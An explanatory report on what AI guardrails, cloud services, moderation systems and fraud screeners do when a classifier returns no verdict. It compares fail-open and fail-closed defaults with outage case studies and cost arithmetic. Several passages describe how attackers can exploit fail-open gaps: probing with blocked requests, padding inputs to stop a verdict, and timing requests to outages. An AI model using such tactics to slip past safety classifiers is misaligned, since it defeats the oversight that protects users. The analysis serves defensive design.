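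Microsoft's Foundry service has similar gaps. An agent's own guardrail completely replaces the one on its underlying model, so if a developer sets up violence checks on the agent's input and output but not on its tool calls, the tool calls aren't scanned for violence. The guardrails also don't cover audio models such as Whisper.

Changing the default doesn't affect these requests, because the system isn't waiting for a verdict on them. To find the gaps, an operator can take a message that the classifier always blocks, send it along every route, and see where it gets through.

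### Defaults that nobody chose

If a program doesn't get the risk score it requested and the programmer wrote no instructions for that case, the program may crash, and the system fails closed. If the programmer wrote a general instruction to log errors and carry on, the system fails open. The program may also fill in a value for the missing score, often zero.

When a system records a missing score as zero, it looks like a real score. On the usual risk scale, zero is the safest score, so the system lets everything through. Cloudflare's bot scores run the other way, with low scores for traffic that is probably automated. When Cloudflare's older software failed to produce scores in November 2025, it gave all traffic a zero, and websites that blocked bots turned away large numbers of real visitors (Cloudflare, 2025). The same programming mistake can therefore fail open in one system and closed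 in another, depending only on which end of the scale means danger.

Mend's *Error handling* describes a similar problem in a software library that adds checks to AI applications. When a check crashes, the library lets the request continue by default. It records in one field that the check failed to run and in another that enforcement was not triggered. A developer who reads only the second field can't tell a check that crashed from one that found nothing wrong.

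The plugin in cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide*, which connects AI agents to a scanning service called Prisma AIRS, does the opposite. After a failed scan, it writes an artificial result of "block" with "critical" severity, so that later checks don't treat the missing result as a clean one. It also adds the category "scan-failure" so that anyone counting blocks can tell an outage from a wave of attacks.

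The safest way to record a missing verdict is as a separate value, along with the reason. Claude Code's list of recent denials shows actions that its classifier rejected, usually with the rule they broke. Anthropic explains that if the classifier's reply was unusable, the action gets a different message and stays off the list. The distinction also protects account records. If a system stored every missing verdict as a flag and restricted accounts after three flags, a user who sent three messages during an outage would be restricted.

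### Documented defaults

If Microsoft's content filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered, according to the company's *Content filtering overview*. Microsoft had documented this behaviour by 2024. The response has the normal status code, and the only sign of the failure is an error message in the filter results, which Microsoft tells developers to check for. A developer who does so can withhold the answer, so the application fails closed even though the filter fails open. But if the application shows text as the model writes it, the user may have read some of the answer before the application can withhold it.

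Cisco's DefenseClaw, which inspects what coding agents do, distinguishes two kinds of failure. If the agent can't reach the inspection gateway, DefenseClaw allows the action and prints a warning. Cisco's *Fail modes* argues that disabling a developer's tool because a background program restarted is worse than a brief gap in inspection. If the gateway sends an unintelligible reply, DefenseClaw also allows the action by default, although Cisco considers this a likely misconfiguration that the operator should hear about.

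Each of the two kinds of failure has its own setting, so an operator who sets one to fail closed may leave the other open. Cisco recommends setting both to fail closed only for regulated services where a missed inspection is unacceptable. A third, older setting defaults to "closed", but the scripts that run the checks don't use it. An administrator could therefore see "closed" in the configuration file of a system that fails open.

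| System | Default when there is no verdict | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's content filter | Allow, with an error in the response | Check for the error and withhold the answer |
| Cisco DefenseClaw, gateway unreachable | Allow, with a warning | Turn on strict availability |
| Cisco DefenseClaw, unusable reply | Allow, with a warning and a log entry | Change a separate fail-mode setting |
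| Mend | Allow, with the failure on record | Tell the library to raise an error |
| cdot65's plugin | Block | Turn off fail-closed mode |
| Claude Code auto mode, action under review | Block | Leave auto mode and approve actions by hand |

Mend calls its fail-open default "fail-safe", the term locksmiths use for a door that unlocks when the power fails. TrueFoundry, which makes another gateway, uses a clearer name for the same choice, "enforce_but_ignore_on_error".

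Vendors have a reason to fail open, because customers notice at once if a safety tool stops their product from working but may never find out about a missed inspection. The argument for failing closed is strongest where a mistake can't be undone, as with the cybersecurity agents for which OpenAI recommends it.

A single product can reasonably use both defaults. Claude Code blocks an action if the classifier gives no verdict. But the main agent can also start helpers, called subagents, and if the classifier is unavailable to review a subagent's finished work, Claude Code still delivers the subagent's report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. The report can't delete anything by itself, and the classifier will review most risky actions that the main agent takes because of it.

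A fail-closed setting works only if the system attempts a check. cdot65's plugin has a mode that runs a scan only when the AI model requests one, and the plugin does not allow this mode to be combined with failing closed. If the model skips the scan during an outage, there is no failed scan to trigger the block.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

The check that failed at Google was Service Control, a program that verifies that each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

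On May 29, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. It released the code region by region, but no policy used the new check yet, so the faulty part never ran during the release. On June 12, somebody added a policy that contained blank fields, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Requests that needed its approval returned errors.

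Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. They had a switch for turning off the new check and had applied it everywhere about 40 minutes after the incident began. In the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage also took down Google's status page, so the first public notice came about an hour late. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) put the disruption to its own services at 2 hours and 56 minutes.

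Google promised to separate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, so that it could still serve requests when one check failed. Failing open is easy to defend for quotas, where it lets some customers briefly use more than their share. It would be dangerous for authorisation, where it could expose customers' data to strangers, and Google didn't distinguish between the two in its short pledge. Google also promised to spread data changes gradually, turn on new code in stages, and make restarting programs wait for random, increasing intervals.

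### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's network carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attacks. Its Bot Management system uses a machine learning model to score every request, and website owners use the scores to decide which bots to admit. The model needs a file listing its input features, and Cloudflare refreshes the file every few minutes because attackers keep changing tactics.

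On November 18, a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates. The software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60, but the new file exceeded the limit. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one, and the two failed differently:

| Version | What happened to the score | What visitors experienced |
|---|---|---|
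| New | The software crashed on an error that the code didn't handle | Error pages |
| Old | Every request got a score of zero | Refusals on sites that blocked bots, and normal service on sites that didn't use the score |

Both versions turned away legitimate visitors, but the old one did less damage because it affected only customers who relied on the classifier, so Cloudflare moved two of its own services onto it at 13:05 UTC. After engineers restored an earlier copy of the file, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

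Customers who weren't already logged in couldn't work around the problem by changing their settings, because Cloudflare's login page relied on another of its products that was also down. Customers can switch a default during an outage only if the switch works without the systems that have failed.

Cloudflare's email security product lost access to a source of information about senders, so it detected spam less accurately but kept delivering mail. Cloudflare reported no critical effect on customers.

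Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, identified two places where a better default would probably have spared customers. The program that read the file could have used validated default values, and the main software could have let traffic pass when Bot Management failed. Cloudflare completed the plan in spring 2026. When Bot Management can't read a new file, it now keeps using the old one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale", or fails open if there is no old file.

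For other products, Cloudflare chose to fail open or closed depending on whether reduced service was better than none. Privacy Guides reported that some customers would probably be able to make this choice themselves. For most websites, a few hours of extra bots are far less harmful than being offline, but this may not be true for a shop selling concert tickets.

### A year of outages in numbers

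If the main model and the classifier each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, a product that fails closed works 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%, of the time. It is down for 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 for the model alone. A product that fails open is down for 8.8 hours and runs unscreened for about another 8.8. If a product uses five such classifiers and fails closed when any of them fails, it works 99.4% of the time and is down for about 52 hours a year.

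Classifier failures often aren't independent of failures in the main model. If both run in the same data centre, one fault may stop both. The default then matters less, because the main model isn't answering requests either.

To see what the two defaults do to users, take a company with a billion requests a year, one in 10,000 of them harmful. The classifier again misses 5% of harmful requests and flags 0.5% of benign ones, and it is down for 0.1% of requests:

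| Requests per year | Fail closed | Fail open |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, allowed while the classifier works | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| Harmful, allowed during outages | 0 | 100 |
| Benign, refused while the classifier works | about 5 million | about 5 million |
| Benign, refused during outages | about 1 million | 0 |

Failing open adds 2% to the harmful requests that get through in a year, while failing closed adds 20% to the benign requests that the system refuses. On ordinary traffic, improving the classifier would prevent far more harm than changing what happens when it is down.

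### If attackers notice, or cause the outage

The table was calculated as if harmful requests were as rare during an outage as at any other time, but attackers can raise the rate by sending more of their requests during outages. If allowing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, failing open is the better choice until the rate rises about tenfold, from 100 harmful requests per million to 1,000. Attackers could cause that increase by moving about 1% of their yearly requests into the outages.

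An outage that fails closed is obvious to everyone, while one that fails open looks like normal service, so attackers have to detect it before they can exploit it. They can do this by repeating a normally blocked request once a minute until the system answers it.

The operator may not know whether an attack is under way either. During Cloudflare's outage, engineers initially and wrongly suspected a large attack. The system kept recovering and failing again because it received a mixture of good and bad files, and Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time.

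An attacker who can make the classifier fail on a particular request is even more dangerous. Suppose 50 benign requests in a million get no verdict because they are unusually long, and attackers pad 10 harmful ones to the same length. One in six requests without a verdict is then harmful, which easily justifies blocking them all. An operator can therefore fail open when the classifier is down for everyone and fail closed when a single request gets no verdict but others do. AISIX does something like the second by default, blocking a streamed answer if it is too long for the system to hold and inspect.

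### Options between open and closed

The simplest response is to send the request to the classifier again. Anthropic has Claude Code retry temporary failures up to 10 times, waiting longer each time. Without the waits, an overloaded classifier would suddenly receive every request several times and take longer to recover, as Google's database did.

Reverting to the last good configuration works well when a bad update caused the failure. For a safety classifier, this means keeping the previous model and its thresholds ready to run. The old version won't recognise the newest attacks, and it doesn't help if the machines or the network are down.

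A simpler classifier can cover those cases if it runs locally. AISIX's keyword and personal-data checks, for example, run inside the gateway, so they don't depend on an outside service. If an outage affects a million requests, 100 of them harmful, a backup that catches 70% of harmful requests and flags 1% of benign ones would stop 70 harmful requests and block about 10,000 benign ones. Failing closed would block all 999,900 benign requests. Card networks use a similar backup to approve payments when a bank is offline. A backup that works 99% of the time and fails independently of the main classifier would also cut the time without any verdict from 8.8 hours a year to about five minutes. But Yang's tests showed that hand-written rules only help with subjects they cover.

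Claude Code has several of these layers. In many sessions, Anthropic's server reviews actions along with the model's other work. If the server doesn't review a session, perhaps because a company's proxy removes the request for review, Claude Code sends the actions to a classifier itself. If that classifier's usual model is unavailable from the provider, it uses another. But if the server reviews the session and returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code blocks the action and can end the agent's turn after ten such responses in a row.

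The system could also send all traffic to a weaker model until the classifier returns. With the earlier figures for a fallback model that enables 20% of the harm, this is better than using the strongest model once the harm rate rises by about a quarter, and better than refusing everyone until the rate reaches about 45 times normal. But the weaker model needs enough spare capacity for the sudden increase in traffic, or the product fails closed anyway.

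Email can wait in a queue for an hour, but a chatbot user won't wait that long. The queue also still has to be cleared after the outage ends. If a classifier normally runs at 80% of its capacity, the backlog from a one-hour outage takes four hours to process. After Cloudflare restored its file, a backlog of login attempts made its dashboard hard to reach for almost another hour. A system can instead deliver messages immediately and check them later. Cloudflare reviewed and dealt with the messages that its email product had failed to move during the outage. A chatbot company can't take back an answer, but it can review the conversation and the account afterwards.

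An agent limited to read-only operation can often still do much of its useful work. When auto mode's classifier is unavailable, Claude Code can still do the reading and editing that the classifier doesn't need to check. cdot65's plugin blocks editing and other sensitive tools after a failed scan. The agent can keep investigating a bug and leave risky changes until the classifier is back. It may still read a web page with hidden instructions in the meantime, so the operator should have the classifier check what the agent read before restoring full access.

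As of May 2026, when a conversation had become too long for auto mode's classifier, Claude Code asked the user to approve the action by hand. If the agent was running with nobody present, Claude Code ended the run, because the conversation would only get longer, so retrying couldn't succeed.

An operator who prefers to fail open can set a time limit on doing so. With a ten-minute limit, users would not notice a restart or a brief network fault, and an outage as long as Cloudflare's would leave only the first ten minutes unscreened. After that, the system could switch to the weaker model or refuse. The limit should apply to the total over a day, because an attacker who can crash the classifier could otherwise get another ten unscreened minutes with each crash.

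## Defaults in content moderation and what changing them did

Social media companies have had to choose between failing open and failing closed for much longer than chatbot companies have. Their classifiers score posts, comments and videos. A platform fails open when it leaves a doubtful post up, and fails closed when it takes the post down. Since 2019, YouTube and Facebook have both changed how they handle doubtful posts and reported some of the results.

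Those accounts use four main measures. Removals are the posts a platform takes down, appeals are users' objections, and reinstatements are the posts it puts back. Prevalence is the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content, so it reflects what the platform misses. Removals alone are hard to interpret because they rise when users post more harmful content, when a classifier catches more of it, and when the classifier makes more mistakes.

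### Spring 2020, without the reviewers

YouTube's classifiers normally pass suspicious videos to human reviewers, who clear millions of them each quarter. When the pandemic kept many reviewers at home, YouTube needed a default for videos that nobody would check in time. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options. YouTube could limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep decisions accurate but leave more harmful videos up. Or it could let software remove videos without human review, knowing that some would be harmless. YouTube chose the software and accepted lower accuracy, particularly on violent extremism and child safety.

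Facebook sent its reviewers home in March 2020. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, explains that it relied more on technology and gave priority to the most harmful content. The figures below come from the two companies' reports, some of them by way of Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Gizmodo:

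| Measure | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube: videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| YouTube: videos removed for violent extremism | about 260,000 | 921,000 |
| YouTube: appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| YouTube: share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Facebook: action on hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Facebook: action on child nudity and exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million |
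| Facebook: action on suicide and self-injury | 1.7 million | 911,000 |

YouTube's post says that removals more than doubled, but these figures give a rise of 87%.

The success rate of appeals is the best evidence that YouTube made more mistakes. Users appealed about 2.9% of removals, up slightly from 2.7% the quarter before, but their appeals succeeded twice as often. The total number of mistakes is much less certain. YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, or 1.4% of those it removed. If unappealed removals had been wrong as often as appealed ones, about 5.6 million removals would have been mistakes. The true number is probably well below that, because people who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal.

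A likely reason for the extra mistakes is that YouTube had built its classifiers to choose videos for human review. A score high enough to justify review may be far too low to justify removal. A chatbot with a clear-or-escalate cascade would have the same problem if the second stage failed and the operator blocked everything the first stage flagged.

YouTube limited the damage to the people who had posted the videos. It added staff to handle appeals and stopped issuing strikes, which count against an account, for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules.

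The benefit is harder to measure. According to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020), 44% of the videos YouTube removed that quarter had no views, and more than 70% had fewer than ten. Fast removal can evidently stop a video before anyone sees it, but some of those videos were harmless, and others might never have found an audience. YouTube was not yet publishing an estimate of prevalence, so nobody outside the company could tell whether viewers saw less harmful content. By September, YouTube was moving back towards human review.

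At Facebook, the effect of having fewer reviewers depended on whether software could do the job alone. Rosen attributes the rise in action on hate speech to better English detection and to new automation in languages such as Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian. Facebook relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and self-injury and to help its software find copies of them. With fewer reviewers, it acted on fewer of these posts, and on Instagram it also acted on fewer posts involving child exploitation. In these categories Facebook in effect failed open, although it focused on the worst cases.

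The reviewers' absence can't explain the whole decline, though. The amount of suicide and self-injury content acted on had already fallen from 5 million pieces in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, and reviewers went home only in the final month of that quarter.

Facebook also lost some of its ability to measure what was happening. It couldn't always offer appeals, and it didn't calculate the prevalence of nudity or of violent and graphic content. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) estimates that less than 0.05% of views went to rule-breaking content about suicide and self-injury. That is a low level, but the estimate doesn't show whether prevalence rose, since it could have gone from 0.01% to 0.04% and stayed under the limit. In the next quarter, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November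 2020* (2020), some measures were returning to normal, but the company was still reserving human review for the most sensitive subjects.

The two companies' figures support the conclusion that taking people out of YouTube's process made its removals less accurate. They aren't enough to show which default did less harm, because the companies measured different things, lockdowns probably changed what people posted, and Facebook was improving its classifiers at the same time.

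### The Christchurch videos

YouTube had tried the same default a year earlier, in an emergency. In March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live on Facebook. Users uploaded copies to YouTube as fast as one per second, according to a *Washington Post* account carried in The Independent's *New Zealand shooting*. YouTube had made a digital fingerprint of the original so software could recognise exact copies and simple variations, but people added watermarks, cut the video into clips of two or three seconds, or turned the figures into animations.

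If a reviewer needs two minutes to watch and judge a clip, one upload per second keeps 120 reviewers constantly busy. A few hours into the crisis, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, decided to bypass the reviewers and remove every video of the attack that the software flagged. Mohan said in KETR's *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings* (2019) that YouTube knew this would also remove legitimate news reports, and that news organisations could appeal the removals.

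There was a good case for failing closed. During those hours, a flagged video was far more likely than usual to be harmful, and each minute of delay meant more viewers and more copies. The decision was also temporary, as YouTube said it would resume human review of these videos when the crisis subsided.

Removing every flagged video still left up the altered clips that the software failed to flag, so YouTube also switched off the option to search for recent uploads. This made new copies harder to find, whether or not the software had recognised them.

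It isn't clear how well this worked. Mohan said YouTube took down tens of thousands of videos, but gave no number for mistaken removals or successful appeals. At a later UK Parliament hearing, the chair said versions of the video had remained on YouTube and other platforms many hours after the attack, and cited reports that some were still there.

### Meta demands more confidence

In January 2025, Meta shifted its default toward leaving posts up when its filters were uncertain. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the filters, which had looked for every kind of violation, would now concentrate on illegal content and severe violations. Meta would act on milder violations only after somebody reported the post. The filters would also need much higher confidence before removing anything, which Zuckerberg admitted would mean catching "less bad stuff".

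Meta gave mistakes as its reason for changing its defaults. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and one or two of every ten removals may have been wrong. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the United States after raising thresholds, turning off automated systems that made too many errors while it worked on them, and sometimes requiring several layers of review before a removal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

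A platform can reduce mistaken removals simply by removing less. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) compares the first quarters of 2024 and 2025. Removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and action on bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million.

Suppose a platform makes 1,000 removals, of which 150 are mistakes. If it then makes only 500 removals and 9% of them are wrong, mistakes fall by 70%, to 45, and correct removals fall from 850 to 455. For each wrongful removal it avoids, the platform leaves up nearly four more rule-breaking posts, unless users report them. That may be a good trade when the posts are insults, but it would be a terrible one when they involve child abuse.

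Meta later began to publish its precision, the share of removals that are correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, and says less than 0.1% of all content was removed by mistake. Users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content that quarter, so even 0.01% would be tens of millions of mistakes. In the latest figures, from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

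Precision reveals nothing about what Meta misses, so prevalence has to fill that gap. Meta says it stayed much the same for most kinds of content. The main exception is violent and graphic content, shown here for Facebook:

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06% to 0.07% | |
| January to March 2025 | about 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was trying to make fewer mistakes |
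| April to June 2025 | higher, no figure in the summary | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19% to 0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15% to 0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20% to 0.21% | Events in the real world |

Reported prevalence roughly tripled in a year and a half. Meta attributes part of the rise in the first half of 2025 to the new default. Later figures are harder to interpret because reviewers began labelling differently. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that later reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, which may have affected the last row. An operator that plans to change a default should keep its method of measuring harm the same during the change, or run the old and new methods side by side for a while.

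The prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, however, fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026. Meta credits language models that caught what its older systems had missed. A better classifier can reduce one type of error without increasing the other, as Anthropic's retrained biology classifier did.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, objects that the new default let threats through. It analyzed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress, according to eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026). Violent threats were four times as common in the six months after the change as in the six months before, and harassment more than doubled. Meta replied that it hadn't seen the report before publication and that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025.

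Both could be right, because Meta averages over all views on its platforms, and a surge of threats against 100 politicians would barely move its figure. Meta's reply also concerned hateful conduct, while the most alarming finding was about threats of violence. But the new default arrived in the same month as a new US administration, which could have made political comments angrier under any rules. Meta had also relaxed some of its rules, such as those on gender and sexual identity. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations, so prevalence can stay flat even if people see more of them.

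Some critics of automated moderation welcomed the change. The civil-liberties group EFF (2025) was encouraged that Meta had recognised its automated systems' mistakes, and hoped the company would apply the looser rules evenly.

Waiting for user reports works only if reporting is easy. In November 2026, Meta avoided an EU fine by promising to simplify how users report illegal content. CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) quotes the EU's technology chief as saying that people would no longer need up to 20 clicks to make a report.

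By June 2026, Meta was also using language models for about half of the cases that people used to review, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Employees quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) say that the models struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts they shouldn't. Meta replies that in its latest tests the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Those figures are averages, so the models could still be worse than people in a language such as Amharic.

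### Showing a doubtful post to fewer people

A platform can also demote a doubtful post, leaving it up but ranking it lower so that fewer people see it. If the demotion is temporary, a reviewer or fact-checker then decides whether to restore the post's normal reach or remove it. If a post would normally get 1,000 views an hour and the review takes ten hours, a demotion that cuts views by 80% would reduce the total before the decision from 10,000 to 2,000.

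Demotion isn't always a useful compromise between leaving a post up and taking it down. If harm and benefit both depend only on the number of views, demotion prevents 80% of the harm of a bad post but also removes 80% of the value of a good one. By the earlier rule for fallback models, its expected loss is then never lower than that of the better of the other two choices.

Demotion helps when it reduces harm more than it reduces value. For example, a false rumour does most of its harm by reaching strangers, while a family photo that a classifier mistakes for nudity keeps most of its value if only relatives see it. Demotion also helps when removal would bring a strike or an accusation.

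Meta has largely given up this middle default. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reports that the company had already let hoaxes awaiting a fact-check reach more people. In January 2025 Meta announced that it was ending most demotions of posts its systems only predicted might break the rules, and requiring more confidence for the rest. A hoax can spread widely in its first few hours, so a correct verdict the next day may come too late to limit its reach.

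Users may also never notice that their post was demoted, and so have no chance to appeal. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 had the same problem. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give users reasons for demoting a post as well as for removing one.

### When nobody can tell how old someone is

In March 2022, the *New York Times* reported that a training document for Facebook's moderators instructed them to "err on the side of an adult" when they couldn't tell whether the person in a sexual image was a child. PetaPixel's *Two Separate Reports Scrutinize Facebook’s Policies and Algorithm* (2022) notes that Apple, Snap and TikTok handled such images differently, and that there is no reliable way to determine age from a photograph.

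The instruction mainly affected whether Facebook reported an image to anyone outside the company. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), according to MyJoyOnline. NCMEC reviews the reports and passes likely crimes to the police. If a moderator classified the person as an adult, Facebook might still remove the image under its nudity rules, but according to Engadget it would not report it. Facebook could therefore fail open on reporting an image even when it failed closed on showing it.

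Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, defended the policy in an interview with the *Times* (reproduced in part by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre), citing the privacy of people who post sexual images of adults and the consequences of a mistaken report. Davis also said that Meta flags far more images than any other technology company. Too many doubtful reports could bury the urgent ones. Meta's platforms sent NCMEC more than 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025, and a different default might have added more.

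The argument for reporting is that a child in one of these images may still be in danger, and nobody has a reason to look if the image isn't reported. Reporting is also a form of escalation, since NCMEC checks the report before the police see it. Suppose one ambiguous image in 20 shows a child. Reporting them all is then worthwhile if missing a child is more than 19 times as bad as making a mistaken report. It surely is if a mistaken report only takes a few minutes of an analyst's time. The answer is less obvious if a mistaken report leads to a police search or a public accusation.

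The harm from a mistake therefore depends on what happens before anyone has confirmed the suspicion, and Meta's account bans show that it can be serious. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes the case of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. After hackers took control of Rodney's accounts, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the *New York Times* intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

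Meta points out that its older tools, not its new models, banned the five accounts the *Times* asked about. That answers the charge against the new models but doesn't help the people Meta banned. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its decisions, is now examining for the first time how the company disables accounts.

To protect children without treating a doubtful image as proof against the account's owner, a platform could hide the image and report it to NCMEC at once, but wait for a person to confirm the violation before deleting the account. YouTube similarly withheld strikes in 2020. OpenAI can more easily treat ChatGPT users of uncertain age as minors, because a misclassified adult gets a restricted account but isn't accused of anything.

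### What the EU requires platforms to publish

The DSA requires all but the smallest platforms to report at least once a year on how they moderate content. If they use automation, the report must describe its purpose and safeguards and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. This breakdown could show whether Meta's models are less accurate in languages with fewer speakers.

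The Act doesn't prescribe a formula for the error rate, so companies can report very different numbers from the same data. Using YouTube's figures for spring 2020, a company could accurately report that it reversed 1.4% of its removals or that it reversed 50% of the removals that users challenged. Neither figure counts harmful videos that the software never flagged, so a platform that fails open could report a very low error rate.

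The DSA also bars platforms from deciding users' complaints solely by automated means. This could matter to Camille Hanson, who also appears in Constantin's article and runs an English-teaching business from Portugal. Meta accused the business of fraud and banned its accounts, which had nearly a million followers. A week later, Meta rejected the appeal and said no further review was possible.

### Restoring a post and withdrawing an answer

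A platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, which limits the harm of failing closed, but the post may return too late to serve its purpose. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high activity and then its network security systems. By the time the account came back, the afternoon was over for many of the people it was meant to reach. In Brazil, where President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting its reach, the company told a court that people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

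A platform can also correct the opposite mistake by removing a harmful video an hour after it goes up, which prevents any later views. A chatbot can't withdraw an answer that the user has already read or copied, so failing open is more dangerous for a chatbot when a single answer can do serious harm. A policy like Meta's of waiting for a report would make little sense for instructions on growing a pathogen, because the person who asked for them won't report the answer.

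The comparison with YouTube gives less support for failing closed when chatbot users ask ordinary questions. YouTube let users appeal and added staff, yet users challenged fewer than 3% of removals. A chatbot user who is wrongly refused often cannot appeal, and an answer that arrives a week later is usually useless. A chatbot company that copied YouTube's 2020 default would wrongly refuse some questions, without the reinstatements that partly corrected YouTube's wrongful removals.

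Outsiders can also check a platform's results more easily than an AI company's, because many posts are public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate could collect millions of comments and dispute Meta's account of them. Chatbot conversations are private, so if an AI company changed its threshold and said that harm had stayed the same, nobody else could count the harmful content that got through.

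## Defaults in payment fraud screening

Payment companies can count missed fraud better than AI companies can count their classifiers' misses, because many cardholders notice and dispute payments they didn't make. They can also estimate the cost of both kinds of mistake. A missed fraud costs somebody roughly the amount of the payment. When a genuine payment is refused, called a false decline, the shop loses a sale and perhaps a customer.

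### One card payment, from score to decision

Suppose someone orders a $120 pair of running shoes from an online shop that takes payments through Stripe. Stripe's screening system, Radar, gives the payment a score from 0 to 99 and assigns it a risk level. These are the defaults in Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*:

| Risk level | Score | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Below 65 | Allow |
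| Elevated | 65 to 74 | Allow, with manual review on some plans |
| High | 75 or above | Block |
| Not assessed | None, for example because the shop opted out | Allow |
| Unknown | None, because the evaluation failed | Allow |

If the order scores 80, Radar blocks it before it reaches the card network. If it scores 68, Radar lets it through, and the bank that issued the card approves or declines it. A shop with manual review can check the order after the bank approves it but before the shoes ship, and refund the payment if something seems wrong. This delays the parcel but not the checkout. A shop that sells game codes can't do this as easily because its customers expect the code immediately.

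The shop can also write a rule that requests 3-D Secure for some payments. The bank then asks the customer to confirm the purchase, for example in a banking app. This is a form of escalation in which the customer does the check.

When an error stops the evaluation, Radar fails open. Stripe records the risk as "unknown", notifies its engineers and lets the payment proceed. Stripe's *Supported attributes*, which lists the values that shops can use in their own rules, includes "not_assessed" but not "unknown". A shop that wants to stop unscored payments may therefore have to find them afterwards and hold the orders.

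Failing open is less risky here than it would be for many chatbots, because the bank still decides for itself whether to approve the payment. If a chatbot's only classifier fails, the main model's own refusals are the one remaining safeguard.

Shops can change the thresholds. On some plans, Stripe now manages the blocking threshold, and the shop chooses between "maximize protection", "balance risk and revenue" and "maximize revenue", according to Stripe's *Radar risk settings*. Stripe uses this choice, which reflects the error the shop minds more, to set the thresholds. The shop has good reason to choose carefully because Stripe holds it responsible for any fraudulent payment it accepts.

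### Why a large purchase needs a lower threshold

As in Elkan's bank example, a large payment needs a lower threshold than a small one. A shop also has to consider its profit margin and the customers it may lose. If a shop with a 5% profit margin accepts a fraudulent order, it loses goods that cost it 95% of the price and pays a $15 dispute fee. If it declines a genuine customer, it loses the profit on the order and has a 10% chance of losing the customer for good, along with $100 in future profit.

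For a $20 purchase, a fraud costs the shop $34 and a false decline costs it $11. By the cost rule derived earlier, the shop should decline the payment if the chance of fraud is above 11/(34 + 11), or 24%. For a $1,000 purchase, a fraud costs $965 and a false decline costs only $60, so the threshold falls to 5.9%. The shop should therefore accept a payment with a 10% chance of fraud at $20 but decline it at $1,000.

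Asking the customer to authenticate changes both limits. Suppose this step stops 90% of frauds but makes 5% of genuine customers give up, which costs the shop as much as a false decline:

| | $20 purchase | $1,000 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed fraud | $34 | $965 |
| Cost of a false decline | $11 | $60 |
| Decline above, if the shop can only approve or decline | 24% | 5.9% |
| Ask for authentication above | 1.8% | 0.34% |
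| Decline even with authentication available above | 75% | 37% |

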